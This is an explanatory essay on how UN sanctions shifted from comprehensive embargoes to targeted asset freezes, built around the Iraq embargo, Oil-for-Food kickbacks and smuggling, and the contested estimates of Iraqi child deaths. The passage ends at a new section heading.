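# From comprehensive embargoes to targeted financial sanctions after Iraq

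## What sanctions are, and how a targeted freeze differs from an embargo

International sanctions are restrictions on trade, money, travel or contact that a state or group of states (the *sender*) imposes on another party (the *target*) to change, limit or condemn what it does. The target may be a country, a company, an armed group or a single person. Sanctions range from a *comprehensive embargo*, which bans nearly all trade and financial dealings with a country apart from narrow exceptions such as medicine, to *targeted* or "smart" sanctions, which apply to named people, entities, goods or activities. An *asset freeze* is a targeted sanction that forbids anyone to move a listed party's funds or make funds available to that party, though the party still owns its funds.

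The United Nations placed a comprehensive embargo on Iraq in 1990 and kept it for almost 13 years. The embargo became notorious for harming Iraqi civilians, and governments turned to asset freezes and other targeted measures, hoping to pressure the people who made the decisions. When a government breaks a rule, does freezing the money of those responsible hurt them more than stopping the country's trade? Governments that agreed on limits for AI would face the same choice if one of them broke the agreement.

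### Who can impose sanctions

The UN Security Council has the widest power to impose sanctions. Five of its 15 members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. A sanctions resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and it then binds every UN member state. The word "sanctions" does not appear in the UN Charter, according to a UN summary of an interview with the sanctions scholar Thomas Biersteker. The power comes from Article 41, which lets the Council decide on "measures not involving the use of armed force". These may include "complete or partial interruption of economic relations". An embargo is a near-complete interruption and a freeze is a very partial one, so the Council could move from one to the other without amending the Charter.

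The Council seldom used this power before the 1990s. It first imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where a white minority had seized power. It chose selective bans in 1966 and a near-total ban in 1968. The set of measures adopted for one situation is called a regime. UN News' *UN sanctions* dates the first regime to 1966, while the fact sheets of the UN Security Council (2023) date it to 1968. The Council had set up 31 regimes by April 2023. *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions*, from the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), counts 14 in force in 2025.

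Regional bodies impose sanctions too. The European Union calls its sanctions "restrictive measures" and had about 35 sanctions regimes in place when the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *Signal, constrain, and coerce*. The African Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS have sanctioned governments and individuals in their regions.

Individual states, above all the United States, also impose sanctions on their own, and the legal status of these sanctions is ambiguous. Gkagkatsis (2025), in *Sanctions and the International Constitution*, points out that a national constitution normally reserves legitimate force to the state, whereas the UN system lets both the Security Council and individual governments use economic coercion.

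Regional or unilateral sanctions accompanied about 90 percent of the UN's targeted sanctions and came before UN action in about 70 percent, according to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017). Targets tend not to distinguish who imposed which sanctions. The overlap also makes effects harder to measure, since a freeze ordered by the Security Council may apply alongside much broader American or European restrictions.

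### What a sanctions committee does

The Council assigns each sanctions regime to a committee made up of all 15 Council members. The committee monitors how states carry out the measures, considers requests for exemptions, and adds people and entities to the sanctions list (*listing*) or removes them (*delisting*). Some committees are helped by a panel of experts, usually five to eight specialists in fields such as arms or natural resources, whom the Secretary-General appoints. Much of the work is clerical. For example, on 4 September 2026 the committee for ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida amended entries on its list of people and entities subject to a freeze (UN Security Council, 2026).

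A sanctions list can be very short. The Central African Republic list named 14 individuals in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *No Changes Made to Central African Republic Sanctions List*.

All of this depends on the permanent members cooperating, and in 2026 they did not. In 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of violating the 2015 nuclear deal, the older UN sanctions on Iran came back into force through a mechanism that Russia and China say was used invalidly. Russia and China therefore refused to recognize the Iran committee. Elected members of the Council normally chair the committees, but the five permanent members must approve the whole slate, so the dispute over one committee delayed the appointment of chairs for the others. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) called this the longest such gap since the Council began recording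 these appointments in 1979. In the meantime, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency handled urgent business such as exemptions and new listing requests. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported that the deadlock reached eight months in August.

Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that in September Russia and China went further and vetoed an extension of the mandate for independent monitoring of the Iran sanctions. Eleven members had voted for the extension. The expert panel had already been empty for a year because appointing its members requires consensus. The Council's orders formally bind everyone, but a single permanent member can block independent monitoring of whether states obey them.

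### One country, two measures

An imaginary country sells oil and buys wheat. Its defence minister has sent troops across a border and keeps 20 million dollars in a foreign bank.

Under a comprehensive embargo, every other government forbids its residents and companies to buy from the country, sell to it or send money there. This restricts oil refiners, wheat traders, shipping lines and the banks that finance the trade, none of which had any part in the invasion. Inside the country, the embargo first affects oil terminal workers and importers whose wheat never arrives, then everyone who eats bread. Government ministers are affected later and indirectly, as the state's oil income dries up, and by then they may be deciding who gets the remaining goods.

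Under an asset freeze, governments put a person, such as a minister, on a list. He still owns his money, but his bank may not let him withdraw or transfer it, and nobody under those governments' jurisdiction may pay him or give him anything of value. Unlike an embargo, the freeze does not stop the country's oil exports or wheat imports. The minister is affected first, when a payment fails, and then the people who depended on his spending. If he had kept his money at home in cash, or in the name of an unlisted cousin, the freeze might not affect him at all.

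An embargo is sure to hurt people, though it may miss the government ministers it is meant to pressure. A targeted freeze is unlikely to hurt the wrong people, but it may not hurt anyone.

Iraq has been subject to both an embargo and a targeted freeze. In August 1990 the Security Council banned all exports from Iraq and nearly all imports and transfers of funds to it, with exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Since 2003 a different committee has kept a list of particular persons and entities connected with Iraq, according to *Sanctions committees*, published by Algeria's foreign ministry.

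Most sanctions lie somewhere between these two. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), the early findings of a group of more than forty scholars and practitioners, arranges them by how well they discriminate between the guilty and everyone else:

- freezes and travel bans on individuals and entities (the most discriminating);
- diplomatic sanctions;
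- embargoes on arms or on goods that help a country build banned weapons;
- bans on single commodities other than oil, such as diamonds or timber;
- bans on aviation or shipping;
- sanctions on core sectors, meaning oil and finance (the least discriminating of the targeted measures);
- comprehensive sanctions, which do not discriminate at all.

Where a sanction falls between an embargo and a targeted freeze depends more on who or what it affects than on its legal form. An asset freeze can target a state, as in 1993, when the Council froze some of Libya's assets abroad because its government would not hand over two men suspected of terrorist attacks on airliners. A freeze on a central bank can affect everyone who uses the currency, so it is much closer to an oil embargo than to a freeze on a minister's bank account.

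Narrow measures also tend to widen in practice. States translate a UN resolution into national law, and private firms apply that law to their customers. A bank that cannot be sure whether a payment might benefit a listed person can protect itself by refusing all business with the country, a practice known as *de-risking*. United Nations University concluded that it was becoming "increasingly difficult to keep targeted sanctions targeted".

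Aid agencies faced a related problem when they needed supplies or services from a company owned by a listed person, because paying for them would breach the freeze. In 2022 the Council adopted resolution 2664, which exempts the funds and goods needed for timely humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. Before that, DPPA acknowledges, agencies had to go through long and often unclear procedures to show that they were complying.

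### Coerce, constrain, signal

The UN and most scholars now distinguish three purposes of sanctions. The first is to *coerce* the target, penalising it so that it changes its behaviour, as when a minister withdraws troops. The second is to *constrain* the target by denying it something it needs, so that the minister can keep the troops in place but cannot pay for shells. The third is to *signal* publicly, to the target and to others who might be tempted to do the same, that the target has broken a norm.

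A sanction can fail to coerce its target but still constrain it or send a signal. If the minister never withdraws but runs short of shells, the freeze has constrained him without coercing him. People who say sanctions "don't work" are usually considering only coercion. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium judged each purpose separately and found, in a preliminary count, that UN targeted sanctions constrained or signalled effectively more than three times as often as they coerced.

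Sanctions coerce by making the target suffer enough that it prefers to give in. They can constrain without causing suffering, since a general who cannot buy missile parts is constrained even if his own household lives as well as ever. A sanction can send a signal without causing suffering or constraining anyone, although one that burdens nobody may not impress many people.

Coercing a government through its whole economy also assumes that the more economic pain a country suffers, the harder its people will press their leaders, and the sooner those leaders will change policy. The peace researcher Johan Galtung, writing about Rhodesia in 1967, called this the "naïve theory" of sanctions. Each step can fail, and people may blame whoever imposed the sanctions or have no safe way to press their leaders. Targeted sanctions are meant to avoid relying on public pressure by putting pressure directly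 on the decision-makers, who can change the policy themselves.

DPPA maintains that Council sanctions are not meant to be punitive and are part of a wider strategy that includes dialogue, mediation and peacekeeping. But a penalty for a past breach that the target cannot undo looks a lot like punishment. The closest of the three official purposes is signalling, because the penalty shows that breaches have consequences.

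### Three tests

Three questions decide whether a freeze does better than an embargo, and the answers need not agree.

1. Did the cost reach the decision-makers?
2. Were other people spared?
3. Did the policy change?

On the first test, "hurt them more" could refer to the rulers' losses in dollars or to their share of the total cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that an embargo costs a country 10 billion dollars a year and the ruling circle bears 2 percent of that, or 200 million. Suppose a freeze costs everyone it affects 60 million, of which 50 million falls on the ruling circle. The embargo costs the rulers four times as much, but the freeze is far better targeted, with five-sixths of its cost falling on them compared with one-fiftieth of the embargo's. Everyone else loses 9.8 billion dollars under the embargo and 10 million under the freeze.

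Someone who cares only about pressure might choose the embargo based on those numbers. Most people would want to know what the extra 150 million of pressure achieved before accepting the other 9.8 billion. Both tests are therefore needed, and the finding that "the sanctions hurt the elite" is incomplete without how much they hurt the elite and who else they hurt.

The third test is the hardest to apply because a target may give in for reasons unrelated to the sanctions. The UN never uses sanctions alone. According to United Nations University, diplomacy and mediation accompany them in 97 percent of cases, and the threat or use of force does in 62 percent. When a policy changes, any of these might be the cause. Passing the first test also doesn't guarantee passing the third, because a leader may lose a fortune and decide that the policy is worth the loss.

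### From Iraq to Stockholm, 1990 to 2003

The move from embargo to freeze took about 13 years.

- **August 1990:** Iraq invaded Kuwait on the 2nd, and on the 6th the Council imposed the embargo with resolution 661.
- **April 1991:** With Kuwait liberated, the Council kept the embargo in place and tied the end of the ban on Iraqi oil exports largely to Iraq's disarmament.
- **1994:** The Council imposed comprehensive sanctions for the last time, in Haiti and the former Yugoslavia. Every new UN regime since then has used targeted measures.
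- **1998:** The UN's own sanctions staff were by now recommending "smart" sanctions, including financial ones, in the UN Sanctions Secretariat's *A Brief Overview of United Nations Applied Sanctions* (1998).
- **2001:** Switzerland's seminars at Interlaken, which had worked out how to apply financial sanctions, led to a published manual. Germany's Bonn-Berlin meetings then took up arms embargoes and travel and air traffic bans, in the order that SECO's *Smart sanctions*, a Swiss government page, gives for the series.
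- **2003:** Sweden's Stockholm meetings, on how to carry out and monitor targeted sanctions, produced their report. In the same year the Council lifted the embargo on Iraq.

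## How the embargo on Iraq worked and who was made to pay for it

The Security Council adopted the embargo by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The stated aim was to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The bans in *Security Council resolution 661 (1990)* covered occupied Kuwait as well as Iraq, and states had to apply them even to contracts their companies had already signed. Much like an asset freeze on a whole economy, the resolution also required states to stop funds and other economic resources from reaching Iraq's government or any business or public utility in either territory.

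The exception for food "in humanitarian circumstances" was narrower than it looks, because the Council let its sanctions committee decide whether such circumstances existed. *Security Council resolution 666 (1990)* added that the UN should work with the Red Cross or similar agencies to distribute any food or supervise its distribution. Before the invasion, Iraq had imported roughly 70 percent of its food and paid for it with oil, so the embargo stopped both the food and the income that bought it.

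A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991, which met the embargo's original aim. In April the Council changed the aim to disarmament. Resolution 687 kept the ban on Iraqi oil until Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles and let inspectors check. Iraq could now import food. Under the terms published with *Resolution nº S/RES/687 (1991) of the United Nations Security Council*, other civilian goods could enter through a "no-objection procedure", meaning a purchase went ahead unless a committee member objected. But Iraq had almost no legal way to earn the money for these imports.

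Little Iraqi oil got out from 1991 to 1996, according to a later UN inquiry chaired by Paul Volcker (Independent Inquiry Committee, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme*, 2005). Iraq produced about 2.1 billion barrels in those years, used 0.6 billion at home and pumped 1.3 billion back underground as crude and fuel oil. That left 216 million barrels, about a tenth of output, for smuggling.

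### How the government adapted

The government began rationing food within weeks of the embargo. Households registered for a ration card and collected staples such as flour, rice, sugar and cooking oil from a local shop at a token price. The system reached most of the population, but it could not make up for the missing imports. By 1994–95 average food supplies had fallen below an estimated 2,000 kilocalories per person per day, according to eight outside researchers whom the Independent Inquiry Committee asked to study the effects on Iraqis.

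Rationing also gave the government more control over people. Officials knew where each family lived and how many people it had to feed, and a family that lived on the ration could not risk losing its card. The researchers concluded that putting food in the hands of a government so intent on controlling people predictably gave it more control. Hardship made Iraqis depend on their leaders for food, while Galtung's "naïve theory" predicts nearly the opposite, that hardship will turn people against their leaders.

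Shortages of foreign currency, trucks and spare parts had a similar effect, because whoever handed them out could reward friends and punish enemies. An official who obtained dollars or tyres at the official price could resell them for far more.

Iraq also smuggled oil. Jordan relied on Iraqi oil and repeatedly asked the Council for formal permission to buy it. The sanctions committee neither granted nor refused permission, and only "took note" of Jordan's plans. Jordan bought about $2.6 billion of Iraqi oil between 1991 and 1996, and Iraq spent much of the proceeds on goods and debt repayments.

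In 1991 the Council twice offered to let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. Iraq turned both offers down, ostensibly because they infringed its sovereignty, but the Independent Inquiry Committee found that its leaders also feared a relief programme would take the pressure off the Council to lift the sanctions entirely. On that reasoning, civilian hardship was useful to them. The Council had put the burden of the sanctions on ordinary Iraqis, and for five years their own government chose to refuse relief that could have eased it.

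### Where the oil money went

By 1995 support for the embargo was weakening inside the Council. The United States and others wanted to preserve it, so they drafted a relief offer that Iraq might find easier to accept, and the Council adopted it in April as resolution 986. Iraq refused the offer at first. That summer Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and disclosed secret weapons programmes, which ended any prospect that the Council would soon lift the sanctions. Iraq signed an agreement with the UN in May 1996. The first oil left in December, and the first goods arrived in March 1997.

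Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, buyers paid for Iraqi oil into an escrow account that the UN controlled at a French bank, BNP. The UN paid suppliers from the same account, so the Iraqi government was never supposed to handle the money. The Council planned to divide the money as follows.

| Use | Share of oil proceeds |
|---|---|
| Civilian goods for central and southern Iraq | 53%, later 59% |
| Civilian goods for the three northern governorates | 13% |
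| Compensation for victims of the invasion of Kuwait | 30%, later 25% |
| UN administration | 2.2% |
| Weapons inspections | 0.8% |

Iraqis paid for Gulf War compensation, the UN weapons inspectors and the running of the Oil-for-Food Programme, which fed them. At first Iraq could sell $2 billion of oil every 180 days. The Security Council raised the ceiling to $5.256 billion in 1998 and removed it in December 1999. In all, 248 companies bought $64.2 billion of oil and 3,614 companies sold Iraq $34.5 billion of goods, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005).

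The programme raised average food supplies to between 2,500 and 3,000 kilocalories a day, enough for most of the population, though the diet was short of vitamins and minerals. UN agencies distributed the goods in the north. The government distributed them in the rest of the country, so its ration system stayed in place, with much more food to hand out.

### How the government got its cut

The UN approved the price of the oil, but Iraq chose the buyers. It also chose its suppliers, except for most goods bound for the north. The UN had reasoned that Iraq knew its own oil trade and that it would be odd for the UN to market oil itself. The Independent Inquiry Committee called the arrangement "a basic but flawed assumption", because a government that can pick its customers can demand something in return.

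Some of Iraq's aims in selling the oil were political. Russian companies received almost a third of it, and French companies came second. Both countries were permanent members of the Security Council and more sympathetic than Britain or the United States to ending the sanctions. Iraq stopped selling directly to almost all American companies in 1998, though 36 percent of its oil still reached the United States through resale. In *Oil for What?* (2005), the economist Paul Heaton examined contract data and found that countries with seats on the Council received more of the underpriced contracts, but he conceded that nobody may ever prove Iraq was buying votes.

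Iraq also gave "allocations", or rights to buy oil, to politicians, journalists and lobbyists whom it considered helpful. They sold these rights to trading companies for a commission. Benon Sevan, the UN official in charge of the programme, was among those who benefited.

Iraq began demanding a cash surcharge of 10 to 50 cents a barrel in the second half of 2000. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a barrel is worth $20 and Iraq gets the UN to approve a price of $19.50. The trader pays $19.50 into the escrow account and 30 cents into an Iraqi account in Jordan, and keeps 20 cents. The escrow account loses 50 cents, about 33 cents of which would have bought civilian goods. The government gains 30 cents that it can spend on anything.

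The actual buyers of the oil paid most of the surcharges into banks in Jordan and Lebanon, and paid more than $52 million in cash at Iraq's embassy in Moscow. Iraq collected $229 million in surcharges, but its demand for them cost the programme far more. Iraq halted its oil sales for twelve days in December 2000, when the UN refused its artificially low prices, and many established buyers then stayed away. The programme lost more than $2 billion in expected revenue in three months.

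Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, used oil prices to estimate how much Iraq collected in bribes. They compared the price gap between Iraqi oil and similar crudes before and during the programme, and treated the widening as a sign of deliberate underpricing. Their central estimate is $1.3 billion, or 2 percent of Iraq's oil revenue, which is more than five times the $229 million in surcharges.

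The investigators worked from the ledgers of Iraq's state oil company and matched more than 98 percent of the listed payments to bank or embassy records. Their figure of $229 million for surcharges is therefore solid, though it leaves out any payments that nobody entered. A price gap can reflect hidden payments, but estimating bribes from it requires an assumption about how much of the discount the traders kept. The Independent Inquiry Committee thought that most of the underpricing probably went to trading firms as profit, and that the oil would have sold at some discount anyway because buyers faced legal uncertainty and the quality of the crude was reportedly falling. The ledger figure is the safer one for surcharges, and the higher estimate is better read as a sign of how much money the low prices made available.

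Kickbacks on imports brought in more. From 1999 Iraq charged suppliers inflated fees for transporting goods inland from the port of Umm Qasr. From August 2000 it also required nearly all of them to pay an "after-sales-service" fee, usually 10 percent of the contract, although no service was provided. A supplier with $100 of goods would write a contract for $110, collect $110 from the escrow account and return $10 to an Iraqi ministry. The supplier lost nothing, because the $10 came out of the fund for food and medicine.

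In the programme's first months, Iraq paid $170 a tonne for one commodity that the investigators examined, close to the $163 they would have expected from the market price plus freight. By early 2003 it was paying $293, against an expected $133, a gap too large for the fees alone to explain. Iraq also had civilian ministries buy goods, most often trucks, that went to the defence ministry, the intelligence service and other bodies that could not legally use the programme.

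Contracts from 2,253 suppliers involved kickbacks, although the investigators cautioned that some of these companies may not have known what their agents were paying.

### How much the government took in

The Independent Inquiry Committee put the government's total illicit income at $12.8 billion, most of it from smuggling.

| Source of illicit income ($ million) | 1991–1996 | 1997–2003 |
|---|---|---|
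| Oil sold to Jordan | 2,600 | 3,377 |
| Oil sold to Syria | – | 3,132 |
| Oil sold to Turkey | – | 807 |
| Oil sold to Egypt and in private border trade | – | 1,075 |
| Kickbacks on imported goods | – | 1,583 |
| Surcharges on oil | – | 229 |
| **Total** | **2,600** | **10,203** |

The investigators had Iraq's own sales records for the smuggled oil, but Jordan, Syria and Turkey did not answer requests for theirs. The kickback total is less certain than the surcharge total because many ministries kept poor records, and documents proved only about $200 million of the after-sales fees. The investigators estimated the rest from contract values and Iraqi orders to charge the fee, and their final report lowered the after-sales figure slightly, from $1.06 billion to $1.02 billion. The overall picture is still supported by a 2004 CIA investigation, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think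 tank, which put smuggling at $10.9 billion and kickbacks and surcharges at $1.7 billion.

Iraq received only about $4.5 billion of its smuggling income in cash and most of the rest in goods, some of which presumably reached ordinary people. Including kickbacks and surcharges, it took in about $6.4 billion in cash over 13 years that no outsider controlled. The investigators found no evidence that individual officials had stolen enough to change the totals much. The money went mainly to the state, which Saddam Hussein controlled.

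Iraq also sold its smuggled oil at a discount, charging neighbours and private traders $5.3 billion from 2000 to early 2003 for crude that would have sold for $7.1 billion at programme prices. If Iraq had sold it legally, the $7.1 billion would have gone into the escrow account, and more than two-thirds of it would have been spent on civilian goods.

### A committee that any member could stop

The sanctions committee, known as the 661 Committee, decided early to act only when all fifteen members agreed. Its minutes record no reason for this. Chairmen had little power of their own, and one joked that he "could say yes to consensus" among the five permanent members.

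Any member of the UN sanctions committee could put a contract on hold by objecting to it. The United States placed most of the holds, usually because it thought Iraq could put the goods to military use. Many ordinary items are *dual-use* in this sense. Chlorine purifies water but can also be made into a weapon, and a truck can carry wheat or soldiers. Researchers for the Independent Inquiry Committee found that holds made medical deliveries less effective and slowed repairs to the infrastructure that protected people's health. Iraq's lack of cooperation added to the delays.

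New rules against corruption, on the other hand, required unanimous consent. When the United States proposed limiting oil sales to established companies, Russia replied that there was no proof of surcharges, and the proposal died. Any member could have put a contract on hold over kickbacks without the others' agreement, but members hardly ever did, even though overpriced contracts helped the government. They were much quicker to hold equipment that might help the army. In 2001 and 2002 UN staff sent the committee at least seventy reports questioning contract prices, and members appear to have put only one of those contracts on hold for that reason. Sevan's office also held back evidence of kickbacks that it had received from suppliers and governments.

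Smuggling continued for similar reasons. The United States tolerated Iraq's trade with its allies Jordan and Turkey but objected to Syria's. Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. When Syria reopened an oil pipeline from Iraq in November 2000, in full view of the press, the committee could not even agree to send a letter asking about it. After Syria joined the Council in 2002, it could block any inquiry into its own smuggling.

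According to a United Nations press release, Volcker told member states in 2005 that, beyond individual corruption, "the politicization of the process" stood out.

### Repairing the embargo, 2001 to 2003

From October 2001 Britain and the United States got round the consensus rule by withholding their approval of the oil price until after tankers had loaded, when the oil's market value was known. This practice, called retroactive pricing, left traders with too little profit to pay surcharges. In April 2001 Iraqi crude had sold for over $4 a barrel less than a comparable American grade, and the gap now narrowed to as little as $1 or $2. Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002. But buyers had also dropped out, and legal exports fell from 620 million barrels in 2001 to 462 million in 2002, so retroactive pricing reduced the money for civilian goods too.

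In mid-2001 the two governments had proposed a more ambitious plan, called "smart sanctions". Iraq would be free to import civilian goods, except those on a list of items with possible military uses, and in exchange the UN would bring Iraq's trade with its neighbours under control. China, France and Russia opposed the plan. The neighbours did too, because they had grown used to buying cheap oil outside the programme.

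Half of the plan took effect. In May 2002, the Council adopted the Goods Review List in resolution 1409. UN officials could now approve anything not on the list without sending it to the committee, while listed items went through a separate review. This removed most of the committee's power to hold up ordinary goods. The border controls, which would have cut into the government's largest source of free cash, never came into force.

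Neither version resembles the freeze on a minister's bank account described earlier. The British and American plan was "smart" in that it treated a water pump differently from a missile part, but it named no members of the leadership.

The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, less than a year after the Council adopted the list, and overthrew Saddam Hussein's government. On 22 May, with resolution 1483, the Council ended the embargo except for the ban on arms, and gave the UN six months to wind up the Oil-for-Food Programme. It also ordered states to freeze the assets of the former government, Saddam Hussein, his senior officials and their close relatives, and to transfer the money to a development fund for Iraq. This goes beyond an ordinary asset freeze because the owners lose the money permanently. It was the first time since 1990 that the Council had aimed a financial sanction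 at Iraq's leaders by name or office, and it did so only after they had lost power.

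## How many children died in Iraq, and how the figure was reached

The best-known charge against the embargo was that it killed half a million Iraqi children. That figure is very probably wrong, though the hardship behind it was real. According to *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (2025), the argument over the deaths was a main reason governments redesigned their sanctions.

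### From mothers' answers to a death rate

Iraq's official records in the 1990s were too patchy to count child deaths from, as most rich countries do, so researchers surveyed mothers instead. Spagat (2010) describes the method in *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions*. Researchers choose small areas at random, then households within them, and interview every woman aged 15 to 49 who has given birth. Each woman gives a *birth history*, meaning the birth date of every child she has had and the date of death of any who died.

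The researchers use these dates to work out what share of children died at each age in a given period. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 babies die before their first birthday, and 10 of every 1,000 one-year-olds die before their fifth. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, so the under-five mortality rate is about 60 per 1,000 live births. Because the calculation combines different age groups, a survey in 1999 can yield a rate for 1998, before any child born that year has turned five. One round of interviews can also cover the previous 20 years.

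The method depends on mothers remembering and reporting deaths, and on interviewers recording what they hear. Older women tend to leave out children who died long ago, which makes past child mortality look lower than it was. The interviews also miss women who have died or emigrated.

Small errors in the child mortality rate produce large errors in the estimated number of deaths. Dyson (2006), in *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990*, puts Iraqi births from 1991 to 2003 at 15.7 million, or about 1.2 million a year. One more death per 1,000 births means about 1,200 more deaths a year, and an error of 10 deaths per 1,000 births over the whole period means more than 150,000.

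### The International Study Team, 1991

The International Study Team, a group of researchers working independently of the Iraqi government, ran the first large survey in August and September 1991, a few months after the Gulf War. Most of the interviewers were Jordanian university students. They visited 271 areas and recorded 16,076 births since January 1985 and 768 deaths. The team estimated under-five mortality at 43 per 1,000 for the years before 1991 and 128 per 1,000 for January to August 1991. On those figures, 46,900 more children died in those eight months than would have at the earlier rate.

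Those eight months included the bombing, two uprisings and the flight of huge numbers of people, and the rise was steepest in the Kurdish north. The survey could not show how many of the deaths were due to the embargo. The team also lacked a date of death for a substantial share of the dead children, and mothers may have left out some deaths from before 1990. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) think the team probably set the earlier rate too low and the 1991 rate too high. The survey is still fair evidence that 1991 was a terrible year, but it cannot show what happened in the 12 years that followed.

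### The Baghdad survey, 1995

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed Baghdad in 1995 with Iraqi government bodies, which this time supplied the interviewers. Child mortality appeared to have risen from 41 per 1,000 for children born in the five years before August 1990 to 198 per 1,000 for those born in the five years after. Two of the researchers, Sarah Zaidi and M. C. Fawzi, estimated in a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet* that 567,000 Iraqi children had died as a consequence of sanctions. They reached this figure by applying Baghdad's rate to the whole country and attributing the entire increase to the embargo.

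Zaidi repeated the interviews in 20 of the 64 areas in 1996. Each team now had a foreign supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer alongside the Iraqi staff. The teams confirmed nine of the deaths that mothers had supposedly reported in 1995 and failed to confirm 65. The new rate was 38 per 1,000. In 1997 she returned to 26 women who had apparently reported a death in 1995 and denied it in 1996. Nine went back to their first account and 13 stood by the denial. Some of the reported deaths turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths.

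Zaidi reported all this in *The Lancet* in 1997 and concluded that the true rate lay somewhere between the two extremes. She later told Spagat she guessed that some Iraqi interviewers had recorded deaths that never happened. They may have feared punishment for finding too few deaths, or hoped that a high number would end the sanctions.

By then the original estimate was famous. The New York Times had reported it under the words "Iraq Sanctions Kill Children", according to The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions*. In *Unsanctioned Suffering*, the Center for Economic and Social Rights, an advocacy group, cited a five-fold rise in child mortality. In May 1996 Lesley Stahl of the American programme *60 Minutes* told Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, that half a million children had died, and asked whether the price was worth it. Albright replied, "We think the price is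 worth it." She later regretted not disputing the number. Zaidi's correction came 17 months after the broadcast, and the press hardly noticed it.

### UNICEF's survey, 1999

In 1999 UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, ran a far larger survey. Interviewers visited about 24,000 households in the centre and south, which Saddam Hussein's government controlled, and 14,000 in the autonomous Kurdish north. UNICEF used a questionnaire similar to those used in other countries and trained the interviewers carefully. An independent panel checked the procedures and the data and found no problems. UNICEF worked with the Kurdish authorities in the north. The Iraqi government supplied the field staff in the centre and south, all of whom were women and either junior doctors or recent medical graduates.

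*Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (2000), by Mohamed Ali and Iqbal Shah, gives the results for two five-year periods.

| Under-five deaths per 1,000 live births | 1984–89 | 1994–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and south | 56 | 131 |
| Kurdish north | 80 | 72 |

The annual rate in the centre and south almost doubled from 59 in 1990 to 116 in 1991, and reached 142 in 1998.

UNICEF's executive director said that there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths from 1991 to 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. In *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq*, Blacker, Jones and Ali (2003) estimated 400,000 to 500,000 excess deaths and attributed them to the Gulf War and its aftermath rather than to sanctions alone. Many people who repeated the number left out the war. As recently as 2025, MR Online wrote that UNICEF had reported more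 than 500,000 child deaths to which sanctions contributed.

Each side in the sanctions debate used UNICEF's findings to support its case. Iraq's representative at the UN spoke of genocide. The US State Department pointed out that the child death rate had fallen in the north, under the same embargo, and blamed Iraq's government for the rise elsewhere. Sarah Graham-Brown, writing for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, doubted the American explanation. UNICEF thought that Oil-for-Food had started too recently to account for the gap between the regions. The north had also received about two-thirds of all foreign aid to Iraq between 1991 and 1996, for 3.5 million of the country's 22 million people. Conditions there were different, and few people asked whether the gap existed.

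### Garfield's estimate

In 1999 Richard Garfield, a public health researcher at Columbia University, tried to estimate the deaths without relying on a mortality survey. *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 through 1998* found no reliable data on child deaths after 1991, but there were good data on nutrition, water quality and literacy for 1996 to 1998. Garfield built a statistical model that predicts child mortality from conditions like these. The model reproduced the rates for 1990 and 1991. For 1996 it gave at least 80 deaths per 1,000, compared with 40 before the embargo.

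From this he estimated at least 100,000 and more likely 227,000 excess deaths between August 1991 and March 1998. He associated about a quarter of them mainly with the war and most of the rest with sanctions. After UNICEF published its survey, he raised the estimate to about 350,000 deaths through 2000.

Garfield's estimate of 227,000 was reached more carefully than the figure of half a million and does not rely on the 1999 survey. But he inferred deaths from living conditions rather than counting them, assuming that hunger and dirty water were as deadly in Iraq as the model implied. Later surveys found about half his rate of 80. The higher estimate of 350,000 draws on UNICEF's data, so it is only as reliable as that data.

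### The surveys after 2003

After Saddam Hussein's government fell, researchers could survey the whole country without its involvement. The UN Development Programme paid for the *Iraq Living Conditions Survey 2004*, which covered 21,668 households. UNICEF and Iraq's health ministry surveyed 18,000 households in 2006 and about 36,000 in 2011.

None of these surveys shows mortality doubling after 1990. All three put the under-five mortality rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000. In the 2004 survey the rate was 36 in 1990 and 38 in 1991, and the yearly figures average 39 for 1984–89 and 38 for 1994–99. UNICEF's 1999 survey had shown a rise from 56 to 131 between the same two periods. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the 1999 data were "evidently rigged", either by interviewers working under pressure or during data entry.

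The Iraq Family Health Survey, which the UN also sponsored, allows a sharper test because its results can be split by region. Spagat compared its estimates with those from 1999.

| Under-five deaths per 1,000, mid to late 1990s | UNICEF survey, 1999 | Iraq Family Health Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and south | 130 | 56 |
| Kurdish north | 68 | 78 |

The two surveys roughly agree in the north, where the Iraqi government had no part in the fieldwork. Where government employees did the interviewing, the 1999 survey's rate is more than twice the other survey's. In the other survey, mortality is higher in the north than in the south, as it was before 1991, which reverses the gap that both sides had argued over.

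The UN revised its estimates in 2009, raising its figure for Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–05 from 57 years to 70. The public inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war cites newer UN estimates of 55 child deaths per 1,000 in 1989, 46 in 1999, 42 in 2003 and 37 in 2010 (Iraq Inquiry's *Civilian casualties*). On these figures, child mortality fell slowly throughout the embargo.

### Did mothers hide deaths, or did officials invent them?

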